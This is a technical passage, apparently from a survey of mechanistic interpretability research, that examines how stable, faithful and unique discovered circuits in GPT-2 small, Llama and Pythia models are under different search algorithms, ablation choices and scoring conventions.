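The models were GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B, an open model from Meta with about a billion parameters. The tasks were IOI, subject–verb agreement and Greater-Than, in which the model should continue a phrase such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17.

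Méloux and colleagues used the bootstrap to make 100 new sets of prompts, and ran the whole search on each. They drew prompts at random from the original set, putting each one back after drawing it, so some appeared several times and others not at all. The average overlap between two of the resulting circuits, across models and tasks, was 0.561. It was 0.790 when they generated new datasets of the same kind and 0.799 when they paraphrased the prompts. The Llama circuits varied more than those from GPT-2 small.

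The bootstrap gave the least stable circuits, which is surprising because a new sample of the same size should in principle vary about as much. Méloux and colleagues take this to mean that the general mechanism is more robust to changes in wording than individual edges are to sampling noise, but they did not paraphrase the subject–verb prompts, so the averages aren't fully comparable.

When edge effects in GPT-2 small were measured by exact patching, one prompt at a time, the standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was often close to half its mean. With estimates from edge attribution patching (EAP), a gradient-based approximation, it often exceeded the mean. So an edge's importance varies between prompts even when measured exactly, and EAP adds more noise.

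An average over many prompts can be reliable even when the effect varies between prompts. If the standard deviation is half the mean, averaging over 100 independent prompts reduces the standard error to about 5% of the mean. That is small for an edge with a large effect, but it is enough to move an edge near the cut-off in or out of the circuit. For GPT-2 small, the overlaps sometimes fell into separate clusters, which could mean that the search was switching between a few distinct circuits. Méloux and colleagues note that a small number of borderline edges could produce the same pattern.

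A more serious limitation is that many of these circuits were not faithful. On average, their output differed from the full model's on 44% of prompts for the bootstrap circuits, 30% with new datasets and 15% with paraphrases. Disagreement among circuits that differ from the full model on almost half the prompts is weak evidence that a model has several faithful circuits.

Their comparison of search settings provides a better case, in which they ran seven versions of EAP and EAP-IG on the instruction-tuned Llama model. They compared each circuit with the median circuit, the most representative of the seven. On Greater-Than, six of the versions had nearly the same error, 0.19 or 0.20, yet their circuits ranged from 10 to 28 edges, and the overlap with the median circuit was as low as 0.086, or three shared edges. On IOI, the lowest overlap was 0.071, or one shared edge, but all seven circuits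 had at most 12 edges and an error of at least 0.69.

Méloux and colleagues distinguish this instability from non-identifiability, which more data would not remove. If the circuits differ because of sampling noise or poor approximations, more prompts or better estimates could make them more similar. Their measurements can't distinguish instability from non-identifiability. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap under the bootstrap is above 0.8. Their own average was 0.561.

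The order in which edges are removed can change the circuit, and more prompts would not always prevent this. The branches of an exact OR gate work equally well on every prompt, so adding prompts would not determine which one ACDC keeps.

### Recovering both branches

One remedy for redundant edges is to test each edge in both patching directions. In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe circuits as combinations of AND, OR and ADDER gates. They built a toy version of each gate with two inputs.

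| Gate | Output with both inputs intact | With one input ablated | With both ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| OR | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| ADDER | 2.5 | 1.5 or 1 | 0 |

Noising, which ablates one input of an intact gate, changes the output of an AND or ADDER gate but not that of an OR gate. Denoising, which restores one input when both are ablated, changes the output of an OR or ADDER gate but not that of an AND gate. Using denoising alone therefore shifts the order dependence from OR gates to AND gates. A greedy search finds both inputs of an OR gate but keeps only one input of each AND gate, and the order in which it removes edges determines which one.

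Most circuit searches use only noising. Chen, Yang and colleagues use both noising and denoising in their version of ACDC. For each edge, they add the increase in divergence from noising to the increase from denoising and compare the sum with the threshold. Each edge of an AND or OR gate has a large effect in at least one of the two tests, so the search keeps both edges regardless of the order in which it tests them. This takes only about twice as many tests as noising alone, whereas testing every combination of edges would be infeasible.

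Running the directions separately also makes it possible to sort the edges by gate type. An edge that only noising finds belongs to an AND gate, one that only denoising finds belongs to an OR gate, and one that both find belongs to an ADDER gate. This works only if the two circuits are about the same size. If the noising circuit is much larger, for example, it will contain ADDER edges that the denoising circuit lacks, and these will look like AND edges.

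They checked the labels on IOI in GPT-2 small by removing one or two edges into the same node. Removing one OR edge had little effect. Removing two AND edges did about as much damage as removing one, while removing two ADDER edges did much more damage than removing one. The labels also fit the roles that Wang and colleagues had assigned the heads. Almost all edges into an OR gate came from heads with the same role, as when several induction heads (one of the classes that detect the repeated name) fed one S-inhibition head. Edges into an AND gate usually came from heads with different roles.

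The combined method made the circuits more repeatable. Chen, Yang and colleagues generated 30 circuits with different random seeds and counted the edges on which each pair differed. For IOI circuits of 5,000 edges, combining the directions reduced this count by an average of 127 for ACDC, 510 for Edge Pruning and 15 for EAP. These reductions are modest, since two circuits of that size could differ by up to 10,000 edges. The published comparison doesn't include the counts themselves, so it doesn't show how much variation remained.

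Noising isn't guaranteed to recover a complete ADDER gate, although Chen, Yang and colleagues argue that it always does because each input makes its own contribution. The three interchangeable edges above could be inputs to an ADDER gate, and ACDC removed one of them. If denoising follows the same squared pattern, the combined increases from noising and denoising are 2, 6 and 10, so a threshold of 4 would again remove whichever edge came first.

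Removing the combined circuits from the model hurt task performance more than removing noising circuits of the same size, as expected if the combined circuits contained more of the redundant routes. But for ACDC and Edge Pruning, the two kinds of circuit were about equally faithful, and Chen, Yang and colleagues acknowledge that this makes it hard to show that the combined circuits are better. According to their analysis, the faithfulness scores are similar because one edge from each OR gate is enough for full faithfulness, so adding a second makes the circuit larger without improving its score.

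## Does the way a circuit is tested change which circuit looks right?

The way a circuit is tested affects which circuit looks right, and changing the test often turns a good score into a bad one. In the original test, Wang and colleagues' IOI circuit recovered 87% of GPT-2 small's logit difference. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, changed details of that test and got scores from below 0% to above 100% for the same circuit. Searches such as ACDC use the same kind of test to decide which edges to keep, so changing the test can also change which circuit they find.

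### Six choices in an ablation test

Miller and colleagues describe an ablation test by six choices:

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Granularity | Treat layers, attention heads and MLP blocks, single neurons or learned features as the components |
| Component type | Ablate nodes, edges or whole paths from input to output |
| Ablation value | Insert zeros, a mean, the value from another prompt, or the value produced by adding random noise to the prompt's encoding |
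| Token positions | Treat all positions alike, or keep each component only at the positions the circuit specifies |
| Direction | Start from the clean prompt and destroy information, or start from the corrupted prompt and restore it |
| Set | Overwrite the circuit or its complement |

They compared seven earlier studies, and no two had made the same six choices.

Ablating whole paths is more precise than ablating edges, but it is often infeasible because the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers.

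Direction and set combine into four different tests:

| Starting prompt | What the researcher overwrites | What should happen if the circuit is right |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | The circuit, with corrupted values | The behaviour disappears |
| Corrupted | The circuit, with clean values | The behaviour returns |
| Clean | The complement, with corrupted values | The behaviour remains |
| Corrupted | The complement, with clean values | The behaviour stays absent |

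The two middle tests both check whether the circuit is enough for the task, but they can give different results. Suppose a proposed IOI circuit contains only the heads that detect the repeated name. Restoring those heads in a corrupted run could bring back the right answer, because the rest of the model is still running and can process their output. If the researcher instead starts from the clean prompt and corrupts everything outside the circuit, the circuit fails because the corrupted components can't use the heads' output.

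Granularity can change how good a circuit looks just as much. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) compared circuits of heads and MLP blocks with circuits of single MLP neurons in five models of up to 4 billion parameters. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they selected the 10% of nodes with the highest attribution scores. A task's circuit consisted of the nodes selected on at least half of its prompts. With EAP-IG, the gradient-based method described earlier, the circuits of heads and MLP blocks contained a median of 88.6% of the nodes selected for a single prompt, while the neuron circuits contained only 3.9%.

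The coarse circuits were consistent but not very task-specific. Ablating a task's own circuit reduced its accuracy by an average of only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating other tasks' circuits. This difference was far larger for neuron circuits. A researcher would therefore prefer the coarse circuits for consistency but the neuron circuits for task specificity.

The attribution method also changed the circuit. At the coarse level, EAP-IG circuits overlapped by only 0.23 with circuits for the same task from relevance patching, a related method that computes the gradient differently. This was less than the 0.56 overlap between EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks.

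### The IOI circuit retested

Wang and colleagues took the mean over sentences with three unrelated names because zero ablation gave noisy results and a mean over the IOI sentences themselves would have preserved too much information. Every IOI sentence repeats a name, so that mean would still carry information about the repetition, which the model must detect.

Miller and colleagues varied this test and found that:

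- ablating edges instead of nodes gave substantially higher scores
- resample ablation gave lower scores than mean ablation, although the difference was statistically significant only for nodes
- treating all token positions alike gave lower scores than respecting the positions in the circuit
- computing the mean over more sentences gave steadily higher scores
- sentences that name the giver first ("John and Mary went to the store, John gave…") gave higher scores than sentences that name the recipient first.

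Miller and colleagues argue that the circuit's specification should settle some of these choices, so that a test ablates edges if the circuit is specified as edges, and distinguishes between positions if it is specified at certain positions. The IOI circuit specifies both edges and positions, but the original test ablated nodes. In the version of the test that best matches the proposed circuit, the circuit's median score is well over 100%, so the parts it leaves out must, on balance, push the model away from the correct name. Wang and colleagues might have chosen different edges if they had seen this score.

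The 87% also depends on leaving the MLP blocks intact. Wang and colleagues report that GPT-2 small can't do the task when every MLP block after the first is ablated. If the test had ablated those blocks as part of the complement, the 26 heads would presumably have failed.

Two other published circuits were similarly sensitive. One completes Python documentation in a four-layer model without MLP blocks. When Miller and colleagues ablated edges, this circuit did much better with mean ablation than with resample ablation. The other recalls whether an athlete plays football, basketball or baseball in Pythia-2.8b. Mean-ablating that entire model leaves accuracy near 33%, the rate for guessing among three sports. Resample-ablating it leaves accuracy at 0%, and the circuit also scored 0% under resample ablation. The corrupted prompt always names an athlete from a different sport, so resampling adds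 evidence for a wrong answer as well as removing evidence for the right one. This doesn't refute the original finding, because the circuit was meant only to locate where the model recalls the fact.

### How much of the model the test ablates

The same pattern appears in other models, and it seems to be strongest when a test ablates most of the network. Bayat Makou and colleagues used ACDC with resample ablation to find circuits in five Pythia models for copying a word that had followed the same five-word sequence earlier in the prompt. When tested with resample ablation, the circuits in the four larger models averaged 88–96% accuracy. Under mean ablation, accuracy was 14–68% across the five models, and under zero ablation it fell below 1% in the three largest. These tests ablated most of each model's edges, and Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute the drop under zero ablation to activations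 unlike any the model normally produces.

The circuits did best under the ablation used to find them. This is no reason to think that ablation is the most accurate, because a search keeps the edges that score well under the ablation it uses.

*Circuit Condensation* (2026) reports an even sharper split. It trains models further so that a behaviour depends on fewer edges, then finds the circuit with resample ablation. Under mean ablation, its circuits for the Python documentation task scored 0.00 in Gemma-3-1B and in one setting of Llama-3.2-3B, but 0.92 in Llama-3.2-1B. Circuits in models without the extra training were about as sensitive to the kind of ablation when the test ablated a similar share of edges. Those that withstood other kinds of ablation generally kept most of the graph.

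Li and Subramani found much closer agreement between zero and mean ablation when they ablated the circuit and left the rest of the model running. For circuits of heads and MLP blocks, the accuracy lost under the two methods had a correlation of 0.97. Their test disturbs a much smaller part of the model, which may explain the difference. But these coarse circuits consist largely of MLP blocks that every task relies on. Removing such blocks could do severe damage whether zeros or means replace their outputs, so the agreement may not extend to circuits with a narrower role.

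### How the scores are averaged

A researcher who has settled all six choices must still combine the results from many prompts. Take two prompts, with these logit differences:

| | Full model | Circuit | Circuit as a share of full model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 4 | 3 | 75% |
| Prompt 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 200% |
| Average | 2.25 | 2 | 137.5% |

Dividing the average for the circuit by the average for the full model gives 2 ÷ 2.25, or 89%, which puts the circuit slightly below the model. Averaging the two percentages instead gives 137.5%, which puts it well above. Wang and colleagues used the first method. Miller and colleagues got substantially higher scores on the IOI circuit with the second.

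Both methods have a weakness. The average of percentages can become extremely large when the full model's logit difference between the two names is close to zero. If that difference is 0.01 on some prompt and the circuit's is 2, that prompt alone scores 20,000%. Miller and colleagues found outliers in the tens of thousands of per cent.

The ratio of averages avoids this problem but lets errors cancel. In the example above, a circuit with a logit difference of 2.25 on both prompts would score 100%, although it does not distinguish between the prompts.

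Some cancelling does happen in the IOI circuit. Its scores on single prompts vary widely even without the outliers, with the middle half spanning up to 50 percentage points. Miller and colleagues conclude that the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts, and they recommend reporting the worst case as well as the average.

Papers from 2026 still follow different conventions. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses mean ablation and a ratio of averages, and sets the zero point at the score of a fully ablated model. *From Trait Vectors to Circuits* (2026) uses corrupted activations and sets the zero point at the corrupted run, so a score of 85% in one paper isn't comparable with 85% in the other. The second paper calls a circuit faithful if it recovers at least 85% of the difference between the clean and corrupted runs, and it doesn't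 cap scores at 100%. A circuit at 150% therefore counts as faithful and one at 80% does not, although 80% is closer to the full model's score.

### A model in which both answers are right

To find out why the ablation matters, Miller and colleagues studied small transformers whose algorithms are known because a compiler, Tracr, converted short programs into their weights. One of these models, X-Proportion, takes a string of characters and outputs, at each position, the fraction of characters so far that are x's. For the string y, x, z, x, w, the correct outputs are 0, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 and 2/5.

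An MLP block marks every x. An attention head then takes these marks from the MLP block, averages them over all positions up to the current one, and sends the result to the output. The head also has an edge directly from the input. This edge carries both the characters and their positions, but the head uses only the positions, to decide which marks to include.

Whether the edge from the input appears to belong in the circuit depends on the type of ablation. Under resample ablation, the researcher replaces the edge's value with its value from another string, such as z, w, w, y, x. The third character is different but still in third place, so the head gets the position information it needs, the output doesn't change, and the edge appears unnecessary. Zero ablation also removes the position information. Without it, the head cannot identify which characters come before the current one, so the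 output is wrong and the edge appears essential.

This difference affected an earlier comparison of search algorithms. Conmy and colleagues tested three algorithms on X-Proportion, each using resample ablation or an approximation to it. But they judged the results against the circuit required under zero ablation, which none of the algorithms fully recovered. Miller and colleagues changed the target to the circuit required under resample ablation and made all three algorithms work on edges. All three then recovered the circuit perfectly, both in X-Proportion and in a second compiled model.

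### A different question, or several answers?

Miller and colleagues conclude that "the ablation partly determines the task". They recommend zero ablation if an IOI circuit should include whatever makes the model produce a name at all, and mean ablation if it should include only what determines which name the model produces.

On this view, the two X-Proportion circuits are the answers to two different questions, each of which has a single answer. One circuit contains the edges whose information varies from string to string, and the other contains every edge the output depends on. Identifiability concerns a fixed set of tests, and these circuits come from different tests, so this case is not an example of non-uniqueness.

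That explanation works well for the choice between zero and resample ablation in a compiled model, but it doesn't cover all the results above. Computing a mean over 200 sentences instead of 100, or taking percentages before averaging instead of after, doesn't change the question being asked about GPT-2 small. When the score changes with these choices, part of it depends on the procedure rather than the circuit.

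*Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) points out that zeroing an irrelevant component in a trained model can give later, relevant components inputs unlike any they normally receive. A search may then keep the irrelevant component only to avoid disrupting the others. In the paper's experiments, zero ablation required more components for good performance. Some of these may carry constant information that the task needs, like the positions in X-Proportion, and others may only prevent a malfunction. A researcher can distinguish the two in a compiled model by reading its program, but can't do this with a trained model.

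Fixing the test also doesn't guarantee a single circuit. Both branches of the toy OR gate pass the same test, and Chen and colleagues' reordered ACDC runs found different circuits using the same ablation. The choice of test therefore adds to the variation that exists even when the test is fixed.

### Selected edges or whole components

Many searches return a list of edges, but most studies then evaluate whole components, according to Bayat Makou and colleagues, who call this source-level evaluation. It keeps all of a component's outgoing edges intact if the search selected at least one of them. Edge-level evaluation keeps only the selected edges.

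Edge-level and source-level tests can ablate very different numbers of edges. A head in the first layer of GPT-2 small has 409 outgoing edges. If a search selects one of them, an edge-level test ablates the other 408, while a source-level test leaves them in place.

Bayat Makou and colleagues measured the effect in the Pythia models. They extracted circuits from five sets of prompts, including one with common words and one with rare words, and took the edges that appeared in the circuits for all five sets as a shared core.

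| Model | Core, edge-level accuracy | Core, source-level accuracy | Difference (points) | Whole circuit, edge-level accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 29.5% | 51.3% | 21.8 | 41.7% |
| Pythia-160m | 61.8% | 95.4% | 33.6 | 92.2% |
| Pythia-410m | 51.4% | 98.9% | 47.5 | 96.4% |
| Pythia-1b | 41.7% | 99.1% | 57.4 | 93.1% |
| Pythia-1.4b | 12.4% | 97.4% | 85.0 | 87.9% |

In Pythia-1.4b, the core answers about one prompt in eight correctly on its own edges, but its score is almost perfect under source-level evaluation. This 85-point gap is for the core, which is only part of a circuit. The whole circuits in that model already average 87.9% at edge level, so source-level evaluation could raise that average by at most about 12 points. The main danger is that a badly incomplete circuit can score well on a source-level test.

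Source-level tests also cannot distinguish between two circuits with the same source components. The test leaves the same edges intact for both, so they get identical scores even if they have no edges in common.

On IOI, Miller and colleagues found the opposite, with higher scores for edges than for nodes. The results are compatible because unselected edges can help or hurt performance. In the copying task, these edges carry information that helps produce the right word, but in IOI they seem, on balance, to weaken the preference for the right name. An edge-level test is therefore not always harder to pass than a node-level test, but only the edge-level test evaluates the circuit as specified.

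### 15,840 settings for one task

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, varied many of these choices together. The EU's AI Act, which motivated the study, requires providers of high-risk AI systems to document the general logic of the system, and a circuit might one day serve as part of that documentation. Mahale asks whether two competent analysts who examine the same model with the same software would file compatible accounts. Mahale pre-registered the study, fixing the analysis plan and success criteria before the main run.

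The model was GPT-2 small and the task was indirect object identification (IOI). The 1,320 searches combined six gradient-based search objectives, seven kinds of ablation, up to four kinds of corrupted prompt, two prompt variants and five random samples of prompts. A seventh objective crashed every time. Combining each search with four evaluation metrics and three thresholds for choosing the circuit's size gave 15,840 settings. Every option came from a published implementation. In 8,279 settings no circuit met the threshold, which left 7,561 usable settings.

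A fixed program turned each circuit into a short statement. In the main version, the statement specifies whether the behaviour depends mostly on early, middle or late layers, and whether the circuit is sparse, moderate or distributed. The most common statement, "early layers, distributed", came from 41.1% of the usable settings, and the next, "late layers, sparse", from 28.5%. Two settings drawn at random gave different statements 73.2% of the time. The highest possible rate with the nine statements that occurred is 88.9%.

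Mahale also proposes a criterion for filing such evidence. At a tolerance of α, at least 1 − α of the defensible settings must produce the most common statement. The loosest tolerance in the plan was 20%, which requires at least 80% of settings to agree, so 41.1% falls well short. Because the criterion measures only agreement, a procedure that gave the same wrong statement under every setting would pass.

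The circuits' median overlap was 4%, but this mostly reflects differences in their size. A third of the circuits had 10 edges and more than a quarter had 10,000. Even when a 10-edge circuit lies entirely inside a 10,000-edge one, their overlap is only 0.1%. The sizes Mahale lists imply that in about 47% of pairs one circuit is at least 25 times as large as the other, so their overlap could not exceed 4% whatever edges they contained.

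Circuit size also inflates the 73.2% rate, because it is part of the statement. When Mahale removed size from the statement and compared only circuits with the same number of edges, the rate fell to 27.1%, still above the plan's 20% threshold for instability. No other control lowered the rate as much. It was 59.4% when all comparisons used the same evaluation metric and 70.1% when they used the same kind of ablation.

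The 27.1% is an average over circuit sizes with very different rates. With the size term left in, which barely changes the total, the rate was between 34% and 58% at every size up to 2,000 edges and zero at 5,000 and 10,000 edges. A circuit of 10,000 edges includes almost a third of the model's connections, so it is no surprise that all circuits of that size fit one broad description.

Mahale compared the circuits with random sets of edges of the same sizes. Overall, the random sets looked more consistent, with a disagreement rate of 67.7% against 73.2% for the discovered circuits. This was also an effect of size, because a random set of 1,000 or more edges touches every component in the model and so always produces the same statement. Among circuits of equal size, and with the size term left in, the discovered ones disagreed 27.5% of the time and the random ones 42.3%. The searches therefore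 find something about the model, even though their settings affect what they find.

About half the settings in the grid failed to produce a circuit, and the failure rate varied with the metric. With comprehensiveness, which measures how much the model loses without the circuit, only 13 of 3,960 settings failed. With sufficiency, which measures how well the circuit does alone, 78% failed. As a result, comprehensiveness accounted for 52% of the results instead of the intended quarter, so the 73.2% is an average over an unbalanced set of choices.

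Many of the usable circuits did the task badly. Accuracy rose with size, from about 51% for the 10-edge circuits, barely better than guessing between the two names, to about 95%. Disagreement among the inaccurate circuits is good evidence that the settings influence what the software returns, but because these circuits aren't faithful, it is weak evidence that GPT-2 small has many faithful circuits for IOI.

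The study covers one model and one task. Mahale had registered a replication on Pythia-160m but had not run it when the paper appeared in August 2026. The grid also leaves out optimal ablation, which replaces an activation with the constant that least harms the model's performance. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) had already used that method to search for IOI circuits. Mahale concludes that 73.2% is a lower bound for the full range of defensible choices, but the rate would fall if most circuits from an added method produced the statement that is already the most common.

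## How different can two equally faithful circuits be?

GPT-2 small contains two circuits that each answer every IOI prompt in the test correctly but share only 4.1% of their edges. Chen and colleagues found this pair with a search that penalised reusing edges from an earlier circuit. Changing the removal order or random seed also produces different circuits, though not by design.

### How the search avoids an earlier circuit

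The search extends DiscoGP, the mask-learning method that Yu, Niu and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Sheaf Discovery with Joint Computation Graph Pruning and Flexible Granularity*. DiscoGP removes both individual weights and edges, but Chen and colleagues remove only edges, by setting them to zero.

Each edge e has an adjustable number lₑ. At every training step the method adds random noise to lₑ and rounds the result to "on" or "off". The function σ(lₑ), which lies between 0 and 1, gives the probability that the edge is on. Training adjusts these numbers to minimise

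L = L_fidelity + λₛ · L_sparsity + λ_c · L_complete + λₒ · L_overlap

where the λs set the relative weight of each term. Write N for the number of edges in the model, C for the circuit and R for the circuit that the search should avoid.

| Term | Formula | What makes it small |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | −Σ log p_C(ŷ), summed over prompts | The circuit gives high probability to ŷ, the full model's own answer |
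| Sparsity | (1/N) Σ σ(lₑ), over all edges | The circuit has few edges |
| Completeness | −Σ (1/K) Σ log p(yₖ), with p taken from the complement | The complement gives all K candidate answers the same probability |
| Overlap | (1/N) Σ σ(lₑ), over the edges in R | The circuit uses few of R's edges |

The overlap term adds a penalty for reusing R's edges. The total penalty for keeping an edge is λₛ/N if it is new and (λₛ + λₒ)/N if it belongs to R. The search will still reuse an edge from R if it improves fidelity or completeness enough to outweigh the extra λₒ/N.

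### Two circuits for IOI

Circuit A has 1,158 edges and circuit B has 1,289. Both are 100% accurate, and their complements score 46.2% and 45.8%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Of the 2,351 edges that appear in either circuit, A and B share 96.

Chen and colleagues describe this overlap as close to what chance would produce. Two random sets of these sizes, drawn from the model's 32,491 edges, would share on average

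1,158 × 1,289 / 32,491 ≈ 46 edges

for an overlap of 1.9%. Random sets would almost never share more than about 65. So A and B have very little in common, but they share twice as many edges as chance would predict. Most of the shared edges are in the early layers.

The two circuits look much more alike in their nodes. A uses 67.7% of the model's nodes and B uses 73.0%, with a node overlap of 64.2%. Chance would give about 54%, because each circuit includes most of the model's nodes. The circuits differ mainly in the connections between nodes.

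Other tasks gave similar results. Several come from BLiMP, a collection of grammar tests.

| Task | Example | Accuracy of the two circuits | Overlap with penalty | Overlap with different seeds only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | "John gave a drink to" → "Mary" | 100%, 100% | 4.1% | 18.5% |
| Gender agreement | "Margaret is describing" → "herself" | 96.0%, 95.3% | 6.2% | 21.0% |
| Pronoun number | "Ruth wasn't discussing" → "herself" | 98.0%, 91.3% | 5.3% | 21.1% |
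| Noun number | "This woman sees these" → "eyes" | 100%, 96.2% | 5.8% | 22.8% |
| Docstring | Naming the next variable in Python documentation | 98.9%, 100% | 11.0% | 21.3% |

Yu and colleagues found about as much overlap between circuits for different tasks as between circuits for the same task from different seeds. Two noun-number circuits from different seeds overlapped by 22.8%, while a noun-number circuit and a circuit for the irregular-noun version of the task overlapped by 21.1%. The comparison is rough because Yu and colleagues pruned weights as well as edges. Still, it suggests that an overlap of around 20% between seeds is weak evidence of a common mechanism, because it does little to distinguish circuits for the same task from circuits for different tasks.

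Repeated searches can also return very similar circuits. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) repeated circuit discovery with three sets of prompts in GPT-2 and three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters, and found overlaps of 0.8 to 1.0. But its circuits consist of the top-ranked edges, so a consistent ranking will produce the same circuit even if other edges would also work. The choice of edges does matter. At the size where the discovered circuits first reached 85% faithfulness, random circuits scored 85.6 to 93.5 points lower.

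### Twenty circuits for each task

Chen and colleagues then ran the search 20 times per task. For IOI, the results were:

| | Different seeds only | With overlap penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average edges per circuit | 987 | 929 |
| Average accuracy | 99.95% | 99.59% |
| Edges in all 20 circuits | 20 | 11 |
| Edges in at least one circuit | 6,560 | 7,382 |

Even the least accurate of these 40 circuits had an accuracy of 98.8%. On the other tasks, the circuits found with the penalty had 9 to 37 edges in common and an average accuracy of 93.9% to 99.0%. The pair with 4.1% overlap is an extreme case. The first two IOI circuits in the penalised series shared 213 edges, an overlap of 12.9%.

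The 20 circuits have 11 edges in common, far more than expected by chance, though Chen and colleagues take the small size of this common set as evidence that the searches are not converging on a shared core. If the circuits were random sets of the same size, any four of them would share an edge only about one time in 50, and all 20 would practically never share one. Random sets would also cover about 14,300 edges between them, roughly twice the 7,382 that the real circuits cover. The search has many solutions, but they all come from less than a quarter of the graph.

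The method gave similarly divergent circuits in Pythia-160m, where the 20 penalised circuits for each task had between 4 and 87 edges in common, depending on the task. These are weaker evidence of several faithful circuits because they were less accurate than the GPT-2 circuits. On IOI they averaged 79.6% accuracy, despite having more than twice as many edges.

### A circuit with three edges

The IOI circuits have only 11 edges in common, but when Chen and colleagues ran those edges alone, accuracy was still above 90%. The other 900 or so edges in a typical circuit therefore raise accuracy by less than ten points. An overlap score counts every edge equally, so it doesn't show that the circuits share the most useful ones.

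An exhaustive search within the 11 edges found a circuit of only three, which is 86.7% accurate with everything else set to zero. Its edges form a single chain:

1. from the input to the first MLP block
2. from that MLP block to the value input of head 7 in layer 10 (counting from 0)
3. from that head to the output.

The circuit includes no edge into the head's query or key, so those inputs are the same at every position and the head attends equally to every token in the prompt. Wang and colleagues had found that this head lowers the logit of the names it attends to. Since "John" appears twice in the prompt and "Mary" once, the head would suppress "John" more, which may be why the circuit succeeds.

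In the intact model, the query and key direct this head mainly to "Mary", and it works against the right answer. If the explanation is correct, the same head helps in the three-edge circuit. The circuit would then use something GPT-2 small learned, but in a different way than the full model does.

### Is the core indispensable?

Chen and colleagues also removed the three edges from the full model, with every other edge still active.

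| Edges removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 100.0% |
| 1 | 99.9% |
| 2 | 99.9% |
| 3 | 99.8% |
| 2 and 3 | 31.6% |
| 1 and 3 | 31.4% |
| 1 and 2 | 31.3% |
| All three | 31.2% |

They conclude that none of the three edges is indispensable. This is true when only one edge is removed from the full model. Within the three-edge circuit, however, every edge is necessary, because the edges form a chain and cutting any of them disconnects the input from the output. Removing any two edges from the full model also makes it do worse than guessing, and it then scores the repeated name above the correct one on more than two thirds of prompts.

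The pattern is also hard to explain. Once edge 3 is removed, edge 2 can affect the answer only through the few components after the head, namely the MLP block in the same layer and the components of the last layer. Yet removing edge 2 as well lowers accuracy from 99.8% to 31.6%. Chen and colleagues don't explain why, and the result needs to be replicated before anyone relies heavily on it.

Their argument against an indispensable core depends more on splitting the task. The IOI prompts come in two templates, labeled by the order of the names. In ABBA prompts, the correct name appears first, as in "Friends Jason and Dustin found a necklace at the office. Dustin gave it to" (answer "Jason"). In BABA prompts, it appears second, as in "Then, Brian and Justin had a long argument. Afterwards Brian said to" (answer "Justin"). The standard task uses an equal mix of the two.

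The three edges look essential on the mixed task. Removing them from circuits already found cut average accuracy to 52.3%, and a new search without them never found a circuit above 80% accuracy. But when Chen and colleagues searched on one template at a time, they found accurate circuits that used less than 3.5% of the graph and none of the three edges. They infer that these edges seem indispensable only because IOI combines two tasks.

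A simpler explanation is that, within one template, the position of the name is enough to determine the answer. A circuit that always copied the first name would be perfect on ABBA prompts without detecting which name is repeated. The mixed task rules out this shortcut, and the task is interesting because it involves detecting the repetition. A circuit found for one template may therefore lack the core only because the easier task doesn't need it.

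Running each template's circuit on the other template would help settle this, since a circuit that copied the first name would score close to 0% on BABA prompts. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) ran this kind of test on GPT-2, using EAP to find circuits with 5% of the edges. The ABBA circuit had a faithfulness of −0.12 on its own template and 0.20 on BABA, while the BABA circuit scored 0.12 on its own and −0.25 on ABBA. These scores are too low to show what an accurate single-template circuit relies on.

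The evidence therefore supports only the claim that the full model can lose any one of these edges without failing at IOI. It doesn't rule out a core for the mixed task and, if anything, suggests a small one, at least for sparse circuits tested with zero ablation.

However, shared parts aren't always important. *Discovering Knowledge-Critical Subnetworks in Pretrained Language Models* (2023) trained masks over GPT-2 small's individual weights to find the weights that particular facts depend on. Subnetworks from three random seeds shared only about 3.7% of their combined weights. Removing just the shared weights did not damage the model's knowledge of those facts.

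### Does the model use a circuit that works alone?

Circuit B answers every prompt correctly with its 1,289 edges. The complement of A contains 1,193 of those edges (93%) and about 30,000 others, yet it gets only 46.2% of prompts right.

The missing 96 edges alone could explain this. All 20 circuits in the later series contained the three-edge core, so A and B probably do too. If so, deleting A from the model also deletes the core, and deleting the core alone takes the full model below chance. We could then infer nothing about A's other 1,155 edges from the near-chance score. The failure of what remains of B would also be unsurprising, since the other IOI circuits fell to around 52% without the core.

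The 30,000 additional edges may also interfere with B. The search selected B's edges to work together while everything else was set to zero. In the complement of A, B's components receive signals from thousands of other edges and may respond differently, so adding edges to a working circuit can break it.

In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use the term context distortion for the way an ablation changes the inputs to the components it leaves in place. They made pairs of equal-sized circuits by swapping components in and out of published ones. They scored each circuit by KL divergence, then checked on new prompts how often it gave the full model's answer under resample ablation. When both tests used resample ablation, the circuit with the lower KL divergence matched the full model's answer less often in 6.1% of IOI pairs and 4.4% of Greater-Than pairs. When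 they computed KL divergence under zero ablation instead, this happened in 19.5% and 53.4% of pairs.

Part of that increase arises because the final check used resample ablation, which favored scores that used it too. In a more direct test, Geng and colleagues took 100 of the cases where the worse circuit persistently scored better and restored some of the signals from the intact model. This reversed the ranking in 96 of them. They had selected these cases, so the figure isn't a general rate, but the result shows that the signals surrounding a circuit can determine which of two circuits scores better.

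Chen and colleagues argue that their circuits are all active while the model runs normally, unlike backup heads, which take over only after an ablation. The complement scores count against the version of this claim in which A and B are independent mechanisms running side by side, like the two identical chains in Wang and colleagues' illustration. If they were independent, B could still do the task after A was removed, but accuracy is then near chance. A and B might still both contribute to the answer as parts of one larger computation, but high accuracy in isolation can't establish that.

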